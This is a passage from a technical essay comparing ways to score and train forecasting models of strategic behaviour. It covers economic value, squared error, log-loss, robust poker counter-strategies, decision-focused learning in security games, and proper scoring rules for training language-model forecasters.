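A single player's choice can also change the median. In the continental divide game, suppose the other six players choose 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 9. If the seventh player expects a median of 7 and takes it as given, the best choice is 5, which earns 83 pennies. Choosing 10 would move the median to 8 and earn 89. It would also put the group on the side of the divide that tends towards the better equilibrium, which pays 112 pennies a round instead of 60. That 52-penny difference in one later round is more than the EWA models' advice was worth over the whole session, which was 42 to 45 pennies.

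In their later manuscript, Ho and colleagues corrected for the boomerang effect by controlling for how following the advice in one period would affect future earnings. The correction doesn't seem to have changed the main result, since self-tuning EWA still added the most value. This result is reassuring for games with groups or random pairing, but it is little evidence about two people who play each other repeatedly.

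### Testing the advice in live play

Camerer and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid assuming that opponents would have made the same recorded choices if the subject had followed the advice. The first is to compare the profits of subjects whose choices often matched the model's recommendations with the profits of those whose choices rarely did. In this comparison, the opponents were responding to what the subjects actually played. But the subjects who matched the advice weren't a random sample. They may have been more skilled in general or had more predictable opponents, and either would make the advice look better than it was.

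The second is to have a computer play according to the model and compare its earnings with those of real subjects. Shachat and Swarthout (2008) did this in *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*. They fitted reinforcement learning and EWA to the play of pairs of people in simple two-by-two games. New pairs then played each other for 23 rounds, after which each person unknowingly played against a program that followed one of the models.

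When people departed from equilibrium, the programs detected it and moved towards the best response, but not far enough to profit. They did not earn significantly more than people in the same role in any of six comparisons, and they earned significantly less in two of them. Against one person who chose the same action in every round, the program played the best response only about 70% of the time.

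This doesn't show that the models would give bad advice, because the programs chose at random with the probabilities that the models predict for people, and so copied people's hesitation as well as their learning. People's choice frequencies were mostly similar whether they faced a program or another person, but this is limited evidence of a small boomerang effect, because the programs exploited people so weakly that people had little to respond to.

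Some older experiments, which Shachat and Swarthout review, come closer to a live test of economic value. They used fictitious play, which forecasts that an opponent will choose each action as often as in the past, and then best-responds to that forecast. In Messick's 1967 experiment, people playing a zero-sum game against this program earned substantially more than their equilibrium payoff. They earned even more when the program based its forecasts on only the last five rounds. The program would have done better by playing its equilibrium strategy than by acting on its forecasts.

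A player who always best-responds to a simple forecast is easy to predict, and people learn to exploit predictable opponents. In a 1962 experiment by Lieberman, the experimenter played his equilibrium strategy for 100 rounds, then switched to choosing his two actions equally often. Subjects gave the best response about 20% of the time just after the switch and about 70% by the end of the next 100 rounds.

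A better forecaster can keep an advantage over an opponent who adapts, at least for a while. The penny-matching program that beat 27 of 30 volunteers played them live, so its winnings already reflect any attempts to outwit it.

### When everyone takes the advice

Advice can lose its value when many players follow it, even if no opponent reacts to a single player who does. In the beauty contest, following self-tuning EWA would have raised a single player's earnings by half. But each round has one fixed prize. If all seven players followed the same advice, they would all pick the same number and each would win a seventh of the prize on average, which is also the average without advice.

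Widespread advice can also make everyone worse off. Suppose the market entry game has 12 players and room for 8, and a model forecasts that 6 of the other 11 will enter. One client acting on the forecast should enter, which would earn $1 instead of the 50 cents from staying out. If all 12 players act on it, they overcrowd the market and earn nothing. But in a coordination game, advice can become more valuable as it spreads. A player in the continental divide game should follow a recommendation to choose 12 if everyone else has heard it too.

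The way people learn can also change, which changes the model's parameters. Camerer and colleagues fitted a version of EWA to the beauty contest in which some players anticipate that others are learning. They estimated that 24% of players did so in their first ten-round game and 77% in their second, even though nobody had given them advice. An adviser relying on the first-game estimate would underestimate how many players anticipated others' learning in the second.

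Camerer and colleagues think that comparing subjects who did and didn't match the recommendations would control for both the Lucas critique and the boomerang effect. The comparison does account for the number of people who happened to match them in the experiment, but it can't show what would happen if far more people did. Testing that would require giving the advice to different shares of a group and measuring everyone's earnings.

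### How far to trust a forecast

Following a forecast completely is also risky if the forecast was wrong to begin with. Suppose a model forecasts that the opponent in matching pennies will show heads 60% of the time. A Matcher who always shows heads gains 0.2 pennies a round if the model is right, but loses one penny a round if the opponent always shows tails. Mixing in some tails shrinks the gain and the loss in proportion, so the possible loss stays five times the expected gain.

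*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposes a way to choose a compromise in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The method assumes that the opponent must follow the model with a certain probability, say 75%, and can otherwise do whatever is worst for the player. The player's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. The probability represents the player's confidence in the model. At 100% the result is an ordinary best response, and at 0% it is an equilibrium strategy of the original game.

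A strategy's exploitability is how far its payoff falls below the equilibrium payoff when it faces the worst possible opponent. Johanson and colleagues prove that the restricted response earns at least as much against the model as any strategy that is equally or less exploitable. This holds because the unrestricted part of the imaginary opponent already exploits the restricted response as much as possible, so a rival strategy that is no more exploitable would do at least as well against that part. If the rival also earned more against the model, it would earn more overall, and the restricted response couldn't have been a best response in the modified game.

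They tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em poker against seven programs. For each program, they built a model from records of its play, typically five million hands, and computed a best response and a restricted response. They set the confidence for the restricted responses so that each one's exploitability was about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths per hand.

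One opponent, A60, was a failed experimental program with serious weaknesses. The averages in the last column are calculated from the published match results.

| Strategy | Winnings against A60 | Average winnings against the seven other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −472 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | 7 |
| Near-equilibrium program | 93 | 51 |

The best response wins a large amount from A60 but loses to the other seven opponents. The restricted response gives up almost three quarters of those winnings to avoid nearly all of the losses. If the other seven opponents are equally likely, the near-equilibrium program does best when the chance of facing A60 is below about 8%, the restricted response between 8% and 23%, and the best response above that.

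Most opponents are harder to exploit, which makes fully trusting the forecast less attractive. Against PsOpti4, a much stronger program, the best response won 137 and the restricted response won 85. The same calculation gives a break-even point of about 80%.

Even a small error in a model can substantially reduce how much a best response wins by. S1239 and S1399 are nearly identical programs that differ only in how long the method for computing them ran. The best response to S1239 beat it by 106, but the best response to S1399 beat S1239 by only 75. The restricted responses to the same two programs beat S1239 by 111 and 105, respectively.

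Johanson and colleagues also built two adaptive players, each of which chose among four counter-strategies according to how well those strategies were doing. One player used restricted responses and the other used best responses. Against two programs from other developers, the player with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program did, while the player with best responses did poorly.

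The limit on exploitability also covers the boomerang effect, because it applies to every possible opponent, including one who has worked out exactly what the player is doing. It would not help in the prisoner's dilemma, where the problem is lost cooperation rather than an opponent who exploits the player in return.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response accepts some risk from the first round. The computer scientists Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm set a stricter standard for repeated zero-sum games. They call a strategy safe if its expected payoff over the whole match is at least what equilibrium play would guarantee, whatever the opponent does. A player can safely exploit an opponent, provided the opponent gives "gifts", which are choices that lose money even against an equilibrium strategy.

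Ordinary matching pennies has no gifts, because someone who shows heads and tails equally often breaks even against everyone. Any attempt to exploit a habit could therefore backfire. Suppose the Mismatcher can also drop the coin, which always costs them a penny. If they do this once, the Matcher is a penny ahead and can risk that penny by showing heads for certain in the next round. If the Mismatcher then shows tails, the Matcher is back to even and returns to mixing heads and tails equally.

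The Matcher has to count expected winnings rather than actual ones. A penny won while showing heads and tails at random came from luck, and an equal loss offsets it on average. If the Matcher risked that penny, it would have an expected loss against a clever opponent.

### Scoring a cautious or noisy player

Economic value normally assumes an exact best response, but a cautious player needs stronger evidence before acting on a forecast. With 75% confidence in the model, a Matcher using a restricted response shows heads for certain only if the forecast of heads is above two thirds, and tails for certain only if it is below one third. Between those thresholds, the Matcher shows heads or tails with equal probability. These two thresholds replace the exact best response's single threshold at one half, and all forecasts between them have the same economic value.

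A noisy player sometimes chooses the worse action, as in quantal response equilibrium. Suppose a player choosing between Safe and Risk follows that theory's formula with λ = 1, and the other player still goes Left 30% of the time.

| Forecast of Left | Payoff with an exact best response | Noisy player's chance of choosing Risk | Noisy player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, 18% | 1.00 | 48% | 1.24 |
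| Truth, 30% | 1.50 | 62% | 1.31 |
| H, 60% | 1.50 | 88% | 1.44 |

Noise shrinks the gap between F and the truth from 0.5 to 0.07. It also lets H, a badly exaggerated forecast, earn more than the truth, because the exaggeration makes the player hesitate less. Economic value is then no longer a proper scoring rule. A cautious player can also earn more from an exaggerated forecast than from the truth. If the true chance of heads is 60%, a Matcher with 75% confidence who hears the truth mixes evenly and earns nothing, while one who hears 70% shows heads and earns 0.2 pennies a round.

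Noise in a player's choices can leave the player worse off than they would be without a forecast. In one of Shachat and Swarthout's games, both players choose Left two thirds of the time in equilibrium. When the EWA program was the second player, it responded to its human opponents in the right direction, but randomness moved its mix of choices towards even, and it earned less than the equilibrium strategy would have guaranteed.

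A cautious player can use a restricted response, which maximises a weighted average of the payoff against the forecast and the payoff against the worst-case opponent. If researchers score forecasts by that same average, the true forecast again scores best or ties for best. Actual earnings are still worth reporting, but exaggerated forecasts can raise them, and such forecasts would harm anyone who took the probabilities at face value.

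## Which measure should compare models, and which should train them

The best measure for training a model may differ from the best one for comparing it with others. D'Eon and colleagues recommend comparing models by the squared error between the forecast and the frequencies in the data. They don't discuss economic value, but their requirements for a good measure apply to it too.

### The case for squared error

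Suppose many people play the same game once. Write p̄(a) for the share who chose action a. The squared error of a forecast f is

$$\sum_a \left(f(a) - \bar p(a)\right)^2$$

The argument for it depends on a narrow definition of when one forecast is better than another. Forecast f is clearly closer to the data than forecast g if, for every action, f's probability lies between g's probability and the observed share. It may equal either of them, but must be strictly closer to the observed share than g's probability for at least one action. d'Eon and colleagues call this a Pareto improvement and build three of their five axioms on it. The last column of the table shows how economic value, measured as the shortfall from the clairvoyant payoff, does on the same tests.

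| Axiom | Accuracy | Log-loss | Squared error | Economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast clearly closer to the data scores better | No | No | Yes | No |
| A forecast clearly closer to the true probabilities scores better on average in new data | No | No | Yes | No |
| The score depends only on the observed shares, not on the number or order of observations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If new data are clearly closer to the same forecast, its score improves | No | No | Yes | No |
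| A forecast that matches the data exactly scores zero | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Accuracy fails as a measure because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. If 6 of 10 people defect, forecasts of 60% and 95% defection both have an accuracy of 60%, although the 60% forecast matches the data exactly.

Log-loss has a less obvious flaw, which is that it can improve when a forecast is further from the observed rate. A model that forecasts 60% defection has a log-loss of 0.673 on those ten people, six of whom defected. If 9 out of 10 defect in a repeat of the experiment, the forecast is well off, but its log-loss improves to 0.551 because the new group is easier to predict. (The paper prints 0.29 and 0.24, the same figures in base-10 logarithms.) The squared error rises from 0 to 0.18, as it should. Summing log-loss instead of averaging it creates another problem, because the total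 depends on the number of people. For a perfect forecast, it doubles from 6.73 to 13.46 if twenty people split 12 to 8 instead of ten splitting 6 to 4.

Much of this is easy to fix by subtracting the lowest log-loss that any fixed forecast could get on the same data. This gives 0 for the original group and 0.226 for the repeat, and it never changes which of two models ranks higher. The remaining problem is that log-loss is infinite whenever a forecast gives 0% to an action that someone chooses. Suppose 100 people choose among three actions and split 1, 19 and 80. A forecast of 0%, 20% and 80% is nearly perfect, and a forecast of 0%, 100% and 0% is terrible, but both have an infinite log-loss. Their squared errors are 0.0002 and 1.30. For models that never forecast 0%, the adjusted log-loss meets all five axioms, so squared error has a smaller advantage than it appears to have in the table.

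Squared error isn't the only measure that passes. d'Eon and colleagues prove that a whole family does, which they call diagonal bounded Bregman divergences. To build one, take a convex function b whose slope stays finite, and add up the gap between its graph and a tangent line, one action at a time:

$$\sum_a \left[b(\bar p(a)) - b(f(a)) - b'(f(a))\left(\bar p(a) - f(a)\right)\right]$$

Setting b(x) = x² gives squared error, which they recommend because researchers already use it. They leave open whether further axioms could single out one member of the family.

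The axioms also assume that many people face the same situation and that the model has too few parameters to fit their behaviour perfectly. Repeated games usually break the first assumption. Hardly any two players share the same last twenty rounds, so each forecast can be compared with only one move. The observed share is then 0 or 1, squared error becomes the Brier score, and even the true probabilities no longer score zero. For large neural networks, d'Eon and colleagues think that strict propriety is enough.

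### A closer forecast that gives worse advice

Economic value fails the axioms about closeness partly because of ties, since many forecasts lead to the same choice and so earn the same value. A defender of economic value could accept these ties, but would find it harder to accept a case where the closer forecast earns strictly less.

With only two possible moves, this can't happen. If the farther forecast is on the correct side of the decision threshold, so is every forecast between it and the truth. Forecasts F and H from the earlier examples don't contradict this, because they err in opposite directions and neither is clearly closer.

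The rule can fail when another player has just three possible moves. Suppose they choose these moves with probabilities 50%, 25% and 25%. You can abstain and get 0, or take a bet that pays 1, 21 or −19, respectively.

| Forecast | Probabilities | Squared error | Log-loss | Forecast value of the bet | Advice | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 1.040 | 1 | Bet | 1 |
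| Near | 60%, 15%, 25% | 0.02 | 1.076 | −1 | Abstain | 0 |
| Far | 70%, 15%, 15% | 0.06 | 1.127 | 1 | Bet | 1 |

Near is at least as close to the truth as Far on every move, and it scores better on squared error and log-loss. Far still leads to better decisions. It underestimates both the move that brings a gain of 21 and the move that brings a loss of 19, and these errors almost exactly offset each other. Near corrects only one of them, so the other is no longer offset.

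The same bet is a counterexample to the axiom about new data. Someone who relies on Near's forecast would abstain. If the observed shares are 80%, 5% and 15%, abstaining is right, because the bet loses 1 on average. If they are 70%, 15% and 15%, the data are clearly closer to Near's forecast, but abstaining misses an average gain of 1.

For someone who faces only this bet, this result counts against the axiom, not against economic value. Predictions that are closer on every move can still be worse for the bet, because its value depends on a weighted sum of the probabilities, and correcting one term of a sum can make the total less accurate. A player who chose Near for its better fit would give up money.

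For someone who wants to know how people behave, this example counts against economic value, because Far's good advice depends on two errors that happen to cancel at these payoffs. Someone relying on Far would turn down a 20-cent ticket that pays $1 if the third move occurs, although the ticket is worth 25 cents, while someone relying on Near would buy it. Near is at least as good as Far for every bet on a single move, whatever the price. Squared error equals twice the average loss from such bets at evenly spread prices, summed over the moves, so it can't favour Far. But it has no particular advantage for someone whose payoff depends on several moves.

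### How much was there to predict?

None of these measures tells a reader whether a score is good. An accuracy of 55% would be remarkable for stock prices and hopeless for planets. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, deal with this by placing a model between a naive rule and the best prediction anyone could make from the same information:

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\text{error of naive rule} - \text{error of model}}{\text{error of naive rule} - \text{lowest achievable error}}$$

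A lookup table can be used to estimate the lowest achievable error. For each combination of features, such as a particular lottery or game, it records what people did in one part of the data and predicts the same for the rest. This works if every combination comes up often. In a study of how people try to imitate random sequences, seven two-valued features gave only 128 combinations, and the best model tested was 24% complete. Cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people value gambles, was 95% complete, even though its mean squared error of 67.38 looks poor without a reference point.

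The share of the available gain has the same form, with payoffs in place of errors and the subjects' own earnings in place of the naive rule. Completeness can be calculated with any measure, but its value depends on the measure. For the player who goes Left with a probability of 10% in half of all rounds and 50% in the rest, the blurred model forecasts 15% and 45%. Compared with always forecasting the base rate of 30%, the model is 55% complete by log-loss and 50% complete by its payoff in Safe or Risk. Its completeness by accuracy is undefined, because forecasting the true probabilities is right 70% of the time, the same as forecasting the base rate.

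A lookup table also gives a workable ceiling for economic value in repeated games, where nobody observes the true probability of each move. The researcher chooses a short history length, counts how often each move followed each history of that length, and calculates the payoff from best-responding to those frequencies. The ceiling depends heavily on the length chosen. Against the matching-pennies player who alternates three heads with three tails, a model that predicts every move will repeat is right two thirds of the time, and best-responding to its predictions earns a third of a penny a round. That is 100% of what anyone could earn knowing only the last move, but 33% of what they could earn knowing the last three.

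Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, warns that lookup tables don't suit most data from outside the laboratory. The usual alternative is to treat a flexible machine-learning model as the ceiling. Several studies that do so find economic models nearly complete, including one that predicts average cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But a very flexible theory can score well just because it could have fitted almost any behaviour. *Theory as data compression* (2026) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which measures how badly a theory fits randomly generated patterns.

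### Why economic value is hard to train on

Most forecasting models learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the score, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that improves it. Economic value usually doesn't provide such a direction. In Safe or Risk, the payoff jumps only at the 20% threshold. Moving a forecast of Left from 18% to 19% doesn't change the payoff, so gradient descent has no basis for adjusting a forecast of 18%. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) describes the gradient as zero or undefined.

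Researchers who train models on the quality of decisions, an approach known as decision-focused learning, replace the steps with something smoother:

- **A noisy response.** The program assumes that the player follows the quantal response formula. In Safe or Risk, the slope of the payoff at a forecast of 18% is then 0.6 if λ is 1 and 4.9 if λ is 10. If λ is 100, the player is almost exact, and the slope falls to 0.01.
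- **Random nudges.** The program averages the payoff over small random changes to the forecast. If these are spread evenly over five percentage points either way, a forecast of 18% leads to Risk 30% of the time and one of 19% leads to it 40% of the time. A forecast of 10% still gets no signal.
- **A substitute loss.** One popular choice, SPO+, is a convex upper bound on the loss from bad decisions. In effect, its gradient depends on whether the decision would change if the forecast's error doubled. With a true probability of 30%, a forecast of 24% already leads to Risk, but doubling its error would give 18%, so training keeps pushing it up.

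All of these can distort the forecast. With a noisy response, for example, the payoff in Safe or Risk keeps rising as the forecast of Left approaches 100%, so training produces good decisions but unrealistic probabilities.

Another remedy is to mix in an ordinary prediction loss. In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) found that the prediction gradient in a budgeting problem was typically 10 to 1,000 times as large as the decision gradient, and often pointed the other way. Simply adding the two therefore trains the model almost entirely on prediction. Jeon and colleagues instead start in the direction halfway between the gradients, and in one version turn gradually towards the decision gradient.

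### Protecting targets from human attackers

Security games are the best-studied case of training a model of an opponent for its economic value. A defender with too few patrols to guard every target chooses the probability of guarding each one. An attacker sees these probabilities and picks a target, and the defender loses points if it is unguarded. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) examined why accurate predictions of attackers weren't enough to find the best defence.

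*End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a defender has one patrol to protect three targets, worth 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to the attacker. The best defence covers each of the two more valuable targets half the time. A defender who estimates the values at 0.5, 0.5 and 0 still finds this defence despite large errors on all three, but a defender who slightly underestimates the two valuable targets and overestimates the third does not.

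They compared two ways of training a neural network to predict attacks. Two-stage training minimises log-loss, then computes the best defence against the predicted attacker. Game-focused training adjusts the network to raise the defender's payoff directly. Because coverage can vary continuously and the modelled attackers choose partly at random, the best defence usually shifts smoothly with the forecast, so the gradient of the payoff is useful for training.

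The harder problem is that past attacks show only how people responded to the defence in place at the time. Perrault and colleagues assume that the chance of an attack on target i is proportional to

$$e^{\,w p_i + \phi_i}$$

where p<sub>i</sub> is the target's protection, w is a negative number and φ<sub>i</sub> is the target's own appeal. Because people spread their attacks over several targets, attack frequencies reveal how the targets compare. The researchers can then remove the effect of the old protection and put in that of a new one.

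They tested this on an earlier experiment with human attackers, which had 44 games with 8 targets and 44 with 24, and 30 to 45 attacks in each game. The game-focused network usually gave the defender a higher payoff than two-stage training did, although its log-loss was 2% to 20% worse. The payoff difference was statistically significant with 24 targets and borderline with 8. The researchers also reported the network's advantage as a percentage, which apparently compares how much each method improved on a simple defence that treats all targets as equally attractive. When they varied the number of attacks per training game, this advantage peaked at 28% with 8 targets and 66% with 24. When they varied the number of training games, it peaked at 33% with 8 targets, but the network did no better than two-stage training with fewer than 10 games. With 24 targets, the percentage was highest with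 only two training games, where two-stage training barely beat the simple defence.

In simulations, the game-focused network made smaller errors on the targets that mattered most to the defender and larger ones elsewhere. Two-stage training caught up in the simulations once it had plenty of data, but not on the human data, perhaps because no amount of data would make the model describe people exactly.

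These payoffs are estimates, though, because nobody attacked the new defences. Perrault and colleagues calculated them by assuming that people follow the formula above, which game-focused training also relied on. If people respond to protection differently, the advantage could be smaller.

### Training for one set of payoffs

Later work has found similar gains and a serious weakness. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) studied games in which defenders must predict where the valuable things are, while attackers already know. One game used the movements of 15 elephants in Etosha National Park, and the other used passenger numbers at 123 Manhattan subway stations. The defenders therefore forecast the stakes of the game, not the opponent's moves.

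| Training method | Elephants: error | Elephants: payoff | Subway: error | Subway: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 0.110 | −0.831 | 0.409 | −13.61 |
| Prediction error, keeping whichever version earned most on held-out data | 0.118 | −0.785 | 0.559 | −13.16 |
| Payoff gradient | 0.433 | −0.404 | 1.104 | −12.83 |
| Alternating between prediction error and payoff | 0.458 | −0.173 | 0.736 | −12.58 |

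The most accurate forecasts earned least in both games. But payoff gradients alone were unreliable. In the elephant game, the standard deviation over five training runs was 0.48, more than the method's average lead over ordinary training. The simple method in the second row needs no payoff gradient and still brought a small improvement.

Handina and colleagues also prove that a player can sometimes earn more by acting on a wrong prediction than on the true one. This is consistent with the proof that the true forecast is always best, because that proof takes the other player's behaviour as given. For example, a firm that overestimates demand may produce more than its equilibrium amount. If a competitor sees this and cuts back, the firm can end up better off than if it had known the true demand.

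The weakness of decision-focused training appears when payoffs change after training. In *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026), police add delays to some roads, and a smuggler then takes the route with the shortest predicted travel time. Suppose route B is really 4 minutes faster than route A, but the smuggler's model predicts a difference of only 2 minutes. The smuggler would choose B either way, so decision-focused training does not correct the error. If the police then add a 3-minute delay to route B, it is still 1 minute faster, but the model predicts that it is 1 minute slower, so the smuggler takes route A.

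On a simulated grid of roads, with costs too complex for the model to learn fully, decision-focused training beat ordinary training when there were no delays. With delays, the extra cost of its routes over the best ones was about 13 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. To fix this, Hartmann and Naghizadeh add delays to the training examples. Adding random delays brought the extra cost to about 3 points below that of ordinary training, and adding worst-case delays brought it to about 6 points below.

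The remedy was less dependable on a map of real roads in Anaheim with simulated costs. With simpler costs, ordinary training beat every decision-focused method once the police added delays, but with more complex costs it lost to all of them by 100 points or more.

Training on varied payoffs brings decision-focused learning closer to using an ordinary scoring rule, because such a rule averages the losses of many decision-makers. Training on economic value therefore makes most sense when the payoffs are fixed and the model or the data are too limited to predict everything accurately. If other people will use a model in other games, its developer should train it with a strictly proper score. The developer can still use economic value to choose among the finished versions.

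### Does it matter which proper score trains the model?

In theory, training with any strictly proper score leads a model to report the true probabilities. With limited training, a score might still produce the best forecasts where it puts the most weight. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested five scores as rewards for the language model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, keeping the data, number of training steps and other settings the same.

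Two of the scores come from the beta family, which lets a researcher choose which thresholds matter most. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to low thresholds, with an average of 20%, and Beta(8,8) to thresholds near 50%. The table shows results on 965 new questions, with every score written so that lower is better.

| Score used in training | Log-loss | Brier score | Beta(2,8) | Beta(8,8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
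| Log-loss | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.0993 | 0.1093 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.0996 | 0.1078 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.1017 | 0.1094 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.1003 | 0.1107 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.1093 | 0.1113 |
| None | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.1067 | 0.1297 |

Training for particular thresholds didn't produce the best model for those thresholds here. The model trained on Beta(8,8) came last among the trained models on Beta(8,8), and did worse than the untrained model on Beta(2,8). The model trained on Beta(2,8) was slightly behind those trained on log-loss and the Brier score, even on Beta(2,8). A score that gives almost no weight to most of the probability scale may give a model less to learn from.

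Most of these gaps are small, and each row comes from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues trained three models on log-loss and three on the Brier score, the order on the Brier score reversed, with log-loss training averaging 0.1651 and Brier training 0.1662. They also didn't tune the settings separately for each score, which may have put the beta scores at a disadvantage. Log-loss and the Brier score therefore both seem to be good defaults.

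Details of the training method can matter as much as the score. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, note that rewarding only correct answers doesn't discourage overconfidence, and that adding a Brier term improves both accuracy and calibration. In GRPO, a training method, the model gives several answers to each question, and the program reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a common step that can undo the benefit of a proper score.

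That division looks harmless, but Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, prove that it can change which forecast the training favours. With large groups, the model learns as if the chance of each outcome were divided by the spread of the rewards when that outcome happens. Suppose the true chance of Left is 30% and the model's forecasts vary slightly around it. Their Brier scores vary 7/3 times as much when the other player goes Left as when they go Right. Training then pushes the forecast towards about 16%:

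$$\frac{0.3/0.7}{0.3/0.7 + 0.7/0.3} \approx 0.16$$

In the experiments, the division made probability scores worse and left accuracy largely unchanged. Accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem in Safe or Risk either. If a model's forecast fell from 30% to 16%, the model would still be right 70% of the time, but the forecast would now be below the 20% threshold, and a player who trusted it would earn 1.0 a round instead of 1.5.
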